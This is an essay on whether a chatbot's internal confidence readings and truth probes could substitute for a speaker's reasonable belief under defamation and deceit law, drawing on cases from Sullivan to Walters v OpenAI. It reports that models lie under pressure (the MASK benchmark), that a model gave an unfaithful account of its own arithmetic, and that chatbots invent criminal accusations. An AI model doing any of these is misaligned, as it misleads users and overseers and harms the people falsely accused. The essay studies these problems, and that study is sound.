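# Can a language model's internal confidence stand in for a speaker's reasonable belief?

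## What would be measured, and what would it replace?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In law and in everyday life, people who say something false often escape blame if they had a reasonable belief that it was true, meaning that they believed it and had adequate grounds for doing so. When a chatbot produces the false statement, no person chose the words, and it is unclear whose belief should count. Researchers can, however, estimate numerically how likely a model's statement is to be correct. Any such estimate is a measure of confidence, whatever its origin, and some of these estimates come from inside the model. Could confidence stand in for a human speaker's reasonable belief?

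In an invented case, a user who is about to hire an accountant gives a chatbot the accountant's full name and asks about her record. The chatbot answers, "A court convicted her of fraud in 2019." The accountant is alive and practicing, and no court has ever convicted her of anything. An investigator then collects four readings, which are also invented.

| Reading (invented) | Value | How the investigator gets it |
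|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the key word, "convicted" | 0.62 | Reads off the probability that the model computed for that word as it wrote the sentence |
| Stated confidence | 95% | Asks the chatbot how sure it is |
| Agreement across repeated runs | 4 of 10 | Asks the same question in ten fresh conversations and counts the accusations |
| Truth-probe score | 0.30 | Runs a small classifier on the model's internal activity; 0 means false, 1 means true |

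Real people have been in the accountant's position. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely reported that the legal scholar Lemley, who co-wrote *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024), had lost a case over stolen trade secrets. Wang and Musser, in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, mention an Australian mayor who ChatGPT falsely said had gone to prison for bribery, and a court reporter who covered child abuse cases and was himself described as an abuser.

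### Where the four readings come from

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. It repeats these steps until the model produces a signal to stop, and the text it has added is the answer.

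In the accountant's case, the loop had reached "A court". The reading of 0.62 means that "convicted" had a 62% probability of coming next. Some of the remaining 38% went to tokens that would have led to the same accusation ("found", as in "found her guilty"), and some to tokens that would have led away from it ("cleared"). So 0.62 is the probability of one word in one position. It also depends on the earlier words, and once a sentence about someone's record begins with "A court", it is already likely to report some kind of trouble.

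Anyone who wants a number for the whole sentence can multiply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define the probability of a whole output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which the model computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, that is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

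Suppose the accusation is eight tokens long and the seven tokens other than "convicted" each had probability 0.8. The product is about 0.13. Longer sentences tend to get lower products, so researchers often take the $n$-th root, which here gives 0.77. The confidence is therefore 0.62, 0.13 or 0.77, depending on whether researchers use the probability of "convicted" alone, the product or the root, a choice unrelated to any facts about the accountant.

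Sampling also explains why ten runs can disagree. Six of the accountant's ten runs, for example, never mention a conviction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured such variation by running each forecasting question ten times and recording the share of runs that gave the most common answer. This measurement requires no access to a model's internals.

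The probabilities come from training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a small correction of the weights. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, on human preferences, and on problems with checkable answers. In the preference stage, people (or another model) compare two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that this stage tunes whole responses, while the earlier ones work token by token, and that much of its effect is on style. After this stage, a probability of 0.62 reflects what raters liked as well as an estimate of what would come next in ordinary text.

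Pretraining and later training both contribute to false accusations. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors that come from pretraining. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An ordinary accountant's professional record, like a birthday, is rarely mentioned and impossible to work out from a pattern. Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

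When the investigator asks how sure the chatbot is, the model samples "95%" token by token, just as it sampled "convicted", and the figure may or may not reflect anything inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where a model's explanation didn't match its computation. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, followed how one of its models added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, but when asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, as a schoolbook would. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some models could at times identify a concept that researchers had planted in their internal activity. The investigator can't tell from the conversation alone whether "95%" accurately reports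 the model's internal state.

That internal activity consists of activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. Researchers can change a pattern of activations to study what it does. In Claude, Anthropic found a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer by default, and a "known entity" pattern that switches off this refusal for names such as Michael Jordan. When the researchers switched off the refusal for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. The same error happens without intervention when a name is familiar to the model but nothing else about the person is. The accusation of fraud could plausibly have arisen this way, if the accountant's name appeared in a few directories and this was enough to switch off the refusal, so that the model made up a record.

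A probe reads activations in bulk. It is a small classifier that researchers train on them while leaving the model unchanged, and in the form that Sarfati and colleagues use it computes

$$f(X) = \langle W, \phi(X) \rangle + b.$$

Here $X$ holds the activations, one row per token, $\phi$ condenses them (for example, by averaging), and $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted during training. A further function can map the result to the range from 0 to 1. To build a truth probe, researchers run many statements known to be true or false through the model, record the activations, and choose $W$ and $b$ so that the scores separate the true statements from the false ones. The accountant's 0.30 means that the activations for the accusation look more like those of the false statements in that collection. We cannot tell from the score whether the resemblance has to do with truth or with something that happened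 to go along with truth in the collection.

### Truth, belief and grounds

Suppose three neighbours each say, falsely, that the accountant has a conviction for fraud. One read it in a reliable newspaper, which had confused her with someone else. Another heard it from a stranger at a bus stop and believed it at once. The third made it up because of a quarrel over parking. Most people would blame the three very differently, because they differ in what they believed and why. How much each difference matters in law depends on the legal standard. Whether a statement was true, whether the speaker believed it, and whether the speaker had good grounds are therefore three separate questions.

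AI research has mostly used the concepts of truth and belief. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods that it believes.

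Measurements also show that a model can be more truthful, in the sense of getting more facts right, without being more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations that gave them a reason to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, and then asked them neutral questions about the same matter to establish what they took to be true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

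The accusation against the accountant is false whatever the readings are. The readings bear only on whether the chatbot was honest, and they conflict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, which is stating something the system assesses as false, from incompetence, which is stating a falsehood it assesses as true. The chatbot was dishonest if we go by the truth probe's 0.30, but incompetent if we go by the 95% confidence it stated. The document also calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true, which may be the fairest description of the accountant's case.

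### The case for looking inside

Courts and acquaintances can't observe a human speaker's belief either, so they infer it from what the person said, did and had reason to know. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who has every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes and wants. No one has all those facts about a person, but Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we nearly have them for an AI system, because its weights, activations, inputs and outputs are all open to inspection. He proposes "thought logging", a system that would use these facts to list what the AI believes and aims at over time, with a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) where one applies. In the accountant's case, the log would give the model's credence, as it wrote, that a court had convicted her.

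This is the strongest form of the proposal. An investigator with access to the model's weights can rerun the same conversation as often as she likes, or change one word and see what follows, which a cross-examiner cannot do with a witness. Early evidence also suggests that a model's internal states contain information that its words leave out. Sarfati and colleagues found that the confidence measured by probes was much closer to the models' actual accuracy than the confidence the models stated.

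There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on behaviour. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that reports its beliefs and a system that says whatever its human evaluators would judge to be true can give identical answers throughout training, then differ on later questions where the evaluators would be wrong. If behaviour does not reveal the difference, the obvious alternative is to examine the system's internal states.

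Even with a complete record of a model's computation, however, researchers can't yet readily interpret it. Chalmers acknowledges that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging exists, and he expects developing one to take decades. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed hours to trace the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of it.

### Three gaps

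Even if we can measure a model's internal confidence well, a defender of the proposal must still show that the signal amounts to a belief, that the belief is reasonable, and that it can stand in for the belief of whoever is responsible for what the model writes.

A signal may track truth without being anyone's belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes on statements that a model believes to be false, says it is "difficult to say in general whether a model believes something" and sets conditions instead. One is that the model does well on training text that it could predict only by having absorbed the fact. That works for well-documented facts but helps little with an accountant who barely appeared in the text. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), model beliefs also depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, and a change of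 context may alter the belief or only set off a role-play. Ren and colleagues ask their neutral question three times and class a model that answers inconsistently as having no belief. If each answer independently had a 40% chance of repeating the accusation, the frequency in the ten runs, all three would repeat it only about 6% of the time. By that standard, the chatbot usually has no belief in the conviction, despite its 95%.

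Even if the model held a belief with a known credence, the credence would show how strongly the model held the belief, but not what the belief rested on. The neighbour at the bus stop may also have been very sure. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, doesn't supply the missing grounds because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain, it is a property of many predictions together. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its 0.7 contains no information about any particular answer. A good track record may give others a reason to rely on the model, but it is not evidence about this accountant. Chalmers imagines an extension, "reason logging", that would record what each belief rests on, and something like it seems necessary here. Evans and colleagues also warn against settling for sincerity, because if training rewards both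 honesty and a useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

The remaining gap is between the model and the company behind it. A chatbot pays no damages, and under defamation law, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains, liability depends on the mental state of the defendant who publishes the statement, which for a chatbot points to the company. A man named Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely reported that he stood accused of fraud and embezzlement (summarised by the Dallas Bar Association, 2026). The company argued that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI was even aware of the output" before the journalist who had prompted it saw it (quoted by the think tank AEI). A truth-probe score would not have answered that argument, because it measures the model's internal state and not what the staff knew. Grimmelmann, in *The Defamation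 Machine*, asks why computers could not be liable if corporations can, and a legal system might one day count a model's internal state as its company's knowledge. Unless that happens, the score matters mainly through what people do with it. A company that ran the truth probe on every answer, saw a score of 0.30 and let the accusation through would be much harder to excuse than one that had no probe, even though the model's activations would be the same in both cases.

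## What must a speaker believe to be excused for saying something false?

Suppose a man who once shared an office with the accountant hears the same question from the same prospective client and gives the chatbot's answer, "A court convicted her of fraud in 2019." He isn't certain. If asked how confident he was, he would say 62%. That number is his credence in the claim, whereas the chatbot's 0.62 was the probability of one word.

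Under the traditional common law of defamation, his belief would not have helped him. People who published a damaging falsehood had to pay damages however careful they had been, a rule the U.S. Supreme Court called strict liability in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Courts and legislatures have since excused some honest mistakes, and the law of fraud has its own excuses. These excuses differ considerably over what the man must have believed and whether his reasons matter.

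### Knowledge and serious doubt

In 1960 the *New York Times* ran an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained some errors. For example, it said that police in Montgomery, Alabama, had "ringed" a college campus, when they had only deployed near it, and that King had been arrested seven times, when he had been arrested four times. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued and won $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proving actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or acted with "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". The Court reasoned that if critics had to guarantee every fact, they would withhold even true statements that they believed.

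Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court explained what "reckless" means in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television a union member's claim that money had passed between a union boss and a deputy sheriff. The claim was false, and he had not checked it with the union office, but the Court ruled for him. A plaintiff must show that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication", not merely that a prudent person would have acted differently. But a speaker does not automatically win by claiming good faith. The Court thought such a claim was unlikely to persuade if the speaker had made the story up, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or published something so improbable that only a reckless man would repeat it.

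Suppose the accountant were the elected city treasurer, so that this standard applied to her. The man is 62% confident, so he sees a 38% chance that he is accusing an innocent woman of a crime, and many jurors would call that a serious doubt. But the Court also describes the guilty state of mind as a high degree of awareness of "probable falsity", and he thinks the accusation is probably true. The Court uses the two phrases interchangeably, but they lead to different results at about his level of confidence. A plaintiff must also prove actual malice with "convincing clarity", which favours him in a close case. If he flatly accused her while only 10% confident that she was guilty, he would be reckless on either wording, and proof of that confidence level would come close to deciding the case.

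A speaker who was 95% sure of a false statement looks safe, but how he stayed so sure may matter. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper had printed a woman's allegations against Connaughton, a candidate for judge, including that he had promised jobs to her and to another witness, Patsy Stephens. Connaughton and five other people had denied her account. He had given the paper tapes of an interview with Stephens, but nobody there listened to them or tried to interview her. The Court repeated that failing to investigate is not enough for actual malice, but it treated "the purposeful avoidance of the truth" differently and upheld the verdict against the newspaper. A reporter who leaves the tapes unplayed may well stay fairly sure of the story, so a high confidence reading on the day of publication could result from that avoidance.

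The Court accepted that a bare denial, however vehement, need not alarm a reporter, because accused people routinely deny accusations. A denial that anyone could check is a stronger warning. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, law professor Eugene Volokh gives the example of a reporter who phones the subject of a story, hears him deny ever pleading guilty to a federal crime, and publishes without looking into it. Volokh calls this textbook reckless disregard.

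### Ordinary care toward private people

US law protects the accountant better than the city treasurer because she is a private person rather than a public official. In *Gertz*, the Court held that the plaintiff, a lawyer, was not a public figure, even though he had written books and held office in civic and professional groups. None of the prospective jurors had heard of him. The Court reasoned that private people have less opportunity to answer a lie in public and have not chosen public life. Each state may therefore set its own standard for their claims, as long as it does not impose liability without fault. According to Volokh, almost all states require at least negligence, even when the matter is of purely private concern.

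Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and here the man's 62% confidence hardly matters. If he is repeating office gossip that he could have checked against court records, he has been careless, and would have been just as careless at 95%. If he had instead read an official court record that a clerk had wrongly filed under her name, and had confirmed it with the court's office, it would be hard to call him negligent, even if he is a nervous man who is never more than 62% confident about anything.

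Under the actual malice standard, a speaker who doubts a statement is more exposed to liability than one who never questions it. The Court in *St. Amant* acknowledged the objection that its test "puts a premium on ignorance" but accepted that drawback to protect open debate about public officials. Justice Fortas, who dissented, thought St. Amant had a duty to check before accusing someone of a crime, but would have protected him if he had checked in good faith and the statement had still turned out to be false.

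The speaker's confidence does affect how much the accountant could win. Under *Gertz*, a plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including humiliation and harm to her reputation. To win punitive damages, or damages presumed without proof of loss, she must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, at least where the subject is of public concern. Evidence that the speaker privately gave the accusation a 10% chance of being true could therefore make a modest award much larger.

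### Honest belief on poor grounds

The English law of deceit lets people who relied on a fraudulent statement sue whoever made it. In 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But the company needed the Board of Trade's consent to use steam. The Board later refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889).

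Lord Herschell, who gave the leading opinion, defined fraud as making a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. He thought recklessness was a case of lacking belief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. But a false statement that the speaker honestly believes is not fraud, even if the grounds for the belief are insufficient. One of the directors, a barrister named Wilde, had known that the company needed consent but took it for granted because the Board had seen the plans and raised no objection. The judge who heard the directors give evidence thought they were telling the truth about what they believed, so their false statement was not fraud.

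In deceit, a speaker's grounds still matter, but as evidence of whether he held the belief. Lord Herschell called the basis of an alleged belief "a most important test of its reality", and a belief may be so baseless that a court concludes the speaker never held it. With a perfect measure of confidence, courts would no longer need to infer belief from its grounds. This would most help sincere speakers whose weak reasons now make them look like liars. But the measure would miss a limit Lord Herschell set. He would treat honest belief as absent if a speaker "shut his eyes to the facts" or purposely avoided inquiring, which resembles what the Ohio newspaper did a century later.

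In our case, the client could sue the man for deceit if she passed over the accountant and lost money by hiring someone worse. Lord Herschell held that a speaker who is conscious of not knowing whether a statement is true has no belief in it. The man, who was 62% confident, might fit that description, or he might be said to believe what he told her because he thought it more likely than not. The judgment doesn't settle how sure a speaker has to be to count as believing a statement. If the client proved fraud, it would not help the man that he meant to protect her, because his motive would be immaterial.

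Defamation law has a version of the same rule. On some occasions, such as a council meeting, English law lets people say defamatory things without liability unless they act with malice. In *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974), a councillor had attacked another councillor in words he honestly believed, though with what the trial judge called gross and unreasoning prejudice. The House of Lords found for the speaker. Lord Diplock said, in a passage reprinted in Alexi's *The law demands no more*, that the law requires "positive belief", which a person can reach carelessly, impulsively or irrationally.

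Lawyers often call this kind of honesty good faith, but the term can also cover more than honesty. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted for business dealings, defines good faith as honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. A merchant who sincerely holds a convenient belief can still fall short of those standards.

### Opinions, and the decision to publish

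Would the man have been better off saying, "I think a court convicted her"? US securities law addresses a similar question. Omnicare, a company selling shares to the public, had stated that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and investors sued when the government alleged otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival has just released a better one, she has made an untrue statement of fact and the company is liable, even if she had no way of knowing. If she says "I believe" first, the only fact she directly affirms is that she holds the belief.

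But sincerity does not fully protect the speaker, because a listener may reasonably take an opinion to imply something about its basis. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects that the company has consulted a lawyer. If it has not, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement can mislead even though the company believes it. The Court did not require every fact to support the opinion. A company need not disclose, for example, that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues. The Court also observed that precise statements suggest more investigation than vague ones. A company's claim to have 1.3 million televisions in its warehouse, for instance, suggests that someone has counted them.

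These rules govern the documents that companies file when they sell shares, but the Court found the same principles in the common law on misrepresentation. By that reasoning, the man's "I think" would be truthful if being 62% sure is enough to count as thinking so. It would still mislead if he had looked nothing up, because a court, a crime and a year sound as if they came from a record that somebody has read.

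In English defamation law, the "reasonable belief" that can protect a defendant is about whether publishing serves the public, not whether the statement is true. Under section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, the defendant must show that the subject was one of public interest and that he "reasonably believed" publishing would serve that interest. When the actor Noel Clarke sued the *Guardian* over its reports of allegations against him, the judge asked whether the subject was of public interest, whether the defendant believed that publishing served that interest, and whether that belief was reasonable, according to Mondaq's *Clarke v Guardian News and Media*. The newspaper won on this defence and also by proving truth (*Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Ltd*, High Court, 2025). Mondaq's *High Court dismisses high profile libel claim* concludes that thorough investigation and verification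 help to make the belief reasonable.

An editor who is 62% sure of an allegation could reasonably decide to publish it after seeking the subject's reply and making the uncertainty plain, while one who is 95% sure but has checked nothing probably could not. The Act even covers some cases where the publisher takes no view on the truth. If the statement is part of an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, the court must disregard any failure to verify the allegation. The man with the 62% belief would struggle to use section 4 at all, because a private tip about an accountant may not concern the public and he has to show that he thought about the public interest.

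### What philosophers think a speaker needs

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about when anyone is entitled to assert something. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that we should assert only what we know. In his best-known argument, you hold one of a million lottery tickets, and the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. I tell you flatly, "Your ticket didn't win." My statement had a 99.9999% chance of being true, but you would be right to feel misled if you learned that I was going only by the odds. Adding more tickets would raise that chance without making the assertion any more proper. According to Williamson, the assertion is improper because I did not know you had lost.

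Nobody can know a falsehood, so the neighbour broke Williamson's rule, even though she had read about the accountant's conviction in a reliable newspaper that had confused the accountant with someone else. Williamson accepts this but says the neighbour can be blameless, because she reasonably thought she knew. On his view, reasonable belief gives a speaker an excuse for breaking the rule but not permission to break it.

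Igor Douven, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Rational Credibility* (2006), finds this needlessly complicated. He proposes that we may assert whatever it is rational for us to believe, which would mean the neighbour did nothing wrong. He argues that this simpler rule explains the evidence as well as Williamson's does. The lottery is the obvious difficulty for the rule, but its defenders can answer that the odds alone don't make it rational to believe outright that a particular ticket lost, however rational it is to bet that it did.

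Jennifer Lackey argues in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that a speaker need not even believe what she says. She imagines a teacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but who recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and teaches it to her pupils for that reason. The teacher doesn't believe what she tells them, so she cannot know it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly. Lackey concludes that it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement, and that she must make it at least partly for that reason.

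Lackey's teacher is close to the opposite of the tramway directors, who believed their statement without adequate grounds, because she has good grounds for her lesson but doesn't believe it. If something in the lesson turned out to be false, she would meet Lord Herschell's definition of fraud, since she would have made a false statement without believing it, although it would be odd to call her a fraud. Lackey's norm differs from the law of deceit in requiring reasonable grounds rather than belief.

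None of the three accounts offers much support for excusing the man with the 62% belief. He doesn't know that a court convicted her, and it would be hard to call outright belief reasonable when he thinks there is a 38% chance that she is innocent. He could properly have said "I have a feeling she was in some trouble, but check." The lottery case also matters for confidence measures, because even a perfectly calibrated 99.9999% confidence that a ticket will lose doesn't entitle anyone to state flatly that it will.

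### What a perfect number would show

The table sets out what each legal standard requires. Its last row shows what a hypothetical device could establish if it reported exactly how sure a speaker was of a statement when making it.

| Standard | Attitude | Grounds | Inquiry when warned | Time that counts | Whose mind or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual malice (US) | No knowledge of falsity and no serious doubts | Only as evidence of belief | Deliberate avoidance can prove recklessness | Publication | The people responsible for publishing |
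| Negligence (US) | None in particular | Yes | Yes | Up to publication | The publisher |
| Deceit (England) | Honest belief | Only as evidence of belief | Shutting one's eyes rules out honest belief | When the speaker makes the statement | Each person sued |
| Opinions to investors (US) | Belief in the stated opinion | Those a reasonable investor would expect | Yes, if an investor would expect it | When the company makes the statement | The company selling shares |
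| Public interest (England) | Belief that publishing serves the public interest | Yes | Usually | Publication | The defendant |
| Could a perfect confidence number show it? | Yes, except for the belief about publishing | No | No | Yes, if someone measures it then | No |

The device would be most useful for judging actual malice and deceit, which depend mainly on the speaker's attitude toward the statement. Genuine confidence of 95% would strongly support clearing the speaker of either, unless he had stayed confident by avoiding the evidence. Under the other standards, a high number would settle little, because a speaker can be 95% confident because of gossip, a court record or wishful thinking.

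Low confidence is informative more often than high confidence. It can amount to the serious doubt that actual malice requires, and under negligence it gives the speaker a reason to check before speaking. A reading of 10% would give a plaintiff strong evidence under most of these standards, but a defendant with a reading of 95% would usually still have to explain what that confidence was based on.

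Courts consider the speaker's state of mind when the statement was made, so it matters when confidence is measured. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's later refusal to print a retraction did not show what its staff had believed on the day of publication. A confidence figure an investigator gets by asking the speaker afterwards, such as the chatbot's "95%", has the same weakness.

A reading taken at the right moment could still measure the belief of someone other than the speaker responsible for the statement. The *Times* had published the advertisement without checking it against news stories in its own files. The Court held that having those stories on file did not mean the newspaper knew of the errors, because knowledge had to be "brought home to the persons in the Times' organization" responsible for publishing the advertisement. Their failure to check the files was negligence at most.

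## Whose state of mind have courts looked for when a machine spoke?

People at the *Times* had decided to print the 1960 advertisement, so the Court knew whose minds to examine. A computer program can make a contract or write an accusation before any human is aware of it. A court that needs to find knowledge or doubt in such a case has to decide whose state of mind to examine, and at what time, because the people who built the program may have last thought about it months earlier.

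### The programmer who chose the price

B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly. The software normally based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it would sell the currency ether at a fallback price Boonen had set, 10 bitcoin per unit. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

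In April 2017 Quoine, the company that ran the exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs, which then stopped placing new orders. Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades there, so ordinary offers gradually ran out. Around midnight on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

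Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a rule that lets a court undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew of it. (A court can sometimes also do this if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known of the mistake.) Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so the majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) looked to Boonen's state of mind. His program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they traced the output back to him as the person who had determined it. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

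The majority would also have considered anything Boonen learned after writing the code, up to the moment the programs formed the contract. Otherwise a programmer could discover that other traders were making a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and defend himself by saying he hadn't known about the mistake when he wrote the code.

Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm in unusual market conditions. He knew that an error might cause a trade at that price, but he thought there could be other causes. The next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority thought it showed only what he believed after the trades. They found that he had neither known of the mistake nor set out to exploit one. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about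 a term of the contract, which weakened Quoine's defence whatever Boonen knew.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought it artificial to judge trades made in April 2017 by what a programmer had been thinking in or before June 2016. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening in the market that night. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did the next morning. Nobody suggested that reversing the trades would do any harm beyond depriving B2C2 of its windfall, so Mance would have let Quoine reverse them.

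### Why a chatbot is a harder case

The majority's method works because Boonen typed in the number 10 and could explain why, but nobody at a chatbot company wrote the sentence "A court convicted her of fraud in 2019." If the accountant's lawyer questioned every engineer who had worked on the model, probably none would have heard of the accountant.

The engineers would be unable to say why the model had accused her even if its output were not random. Unlike Boonen's program, a chatbot samples its words, but a company could make its model always choose the most probable token, and then, in principle, the same question would always get the same answer. The Singapore Court of Appeal also described Boonen's software as doing "just what it was programmed to do", and this is the part of the description that does not fit a language model. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for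 artificial intelligence that might be said "to have a mind of its own".

Some of the majority's reasoning applies better to chatbots. The majority accepted that programmers need not foresee the exact mistake, as long as they have the relevant type of mistake in mind. Chatbot companies know that their models invent facts about people, even if they can't predict which facts or people. The rule about later knowledge also fits chatbots, because a company may learn of a false accusation while the model is still repeating it. Neither point binds a court hearing a defamation claim, since *Quoine* was about contracts, but American plaintiffs have made similar arguments.

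Mance's test avoids the search for a programmer but is hard to apply to the accountant's case. Anyone who knows the market can see that a price 250 times too high must be an error. A false sentence about a conviction looks like a true one, so a reasonable reader would need some other reason to doubt it, such as a search of court records that found nothing. A truth-probe score of 0.30 might be such a reason, if the probe were reliable and we assumed that the reader could see the score. The test would then give measurements of the model a larger role than the majority's approach does. However, it would judge the company by what a reasonable observer would have concluded, which is closer to negligence than to actual malice.

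### Knowing that the model makes things up

Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and gun-rights campaigner, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's false report that he stood accused of embezzlement. He argued that the company was at fault because it knew its chatbot invented things. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and the chatbot answered that the complaint accused Walters of taking the foundation's money. Riehl already knew that ChatGPT could produce fiction and that the lawsuit was more recent than the chatbot's data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes the court's order at length.

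In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the judge gave three independent reasons. Only one was about fault. Cason also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, with his experience and after repeated disclaimers, would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. The third reason was that Walters had conceded he suffered no actual damages. OpenAI would have won on either of the last two grounds even if someone at the company had known the answer was false.

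Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court assessed negligence by comparing OpenAI with a reasonable publisher of typical skill and experience. Walters offered no evidence of what precautions such a publisher would have taken. His lawyer argued instead that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up falsehoods about people, the ABA Journal reported. Judge Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, any company operating a language model would be liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would amount to strict liability.

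Walters was a public figure, so he also needed proof of actual malice to win. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. She also relied on unrebutted testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors.

The expert's evidence seems better suited to negligence than to actual malice. A newspaper with the best fact-checkers can still print a story its editor knows is false, and the fact-checkers would be no defence. This did not affect Walters's case, because nobody at OpenAI had considered the statement about him. The testimony also has a weakness as evidence of reasonable care. A post on Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, whereas smaller companies may not.

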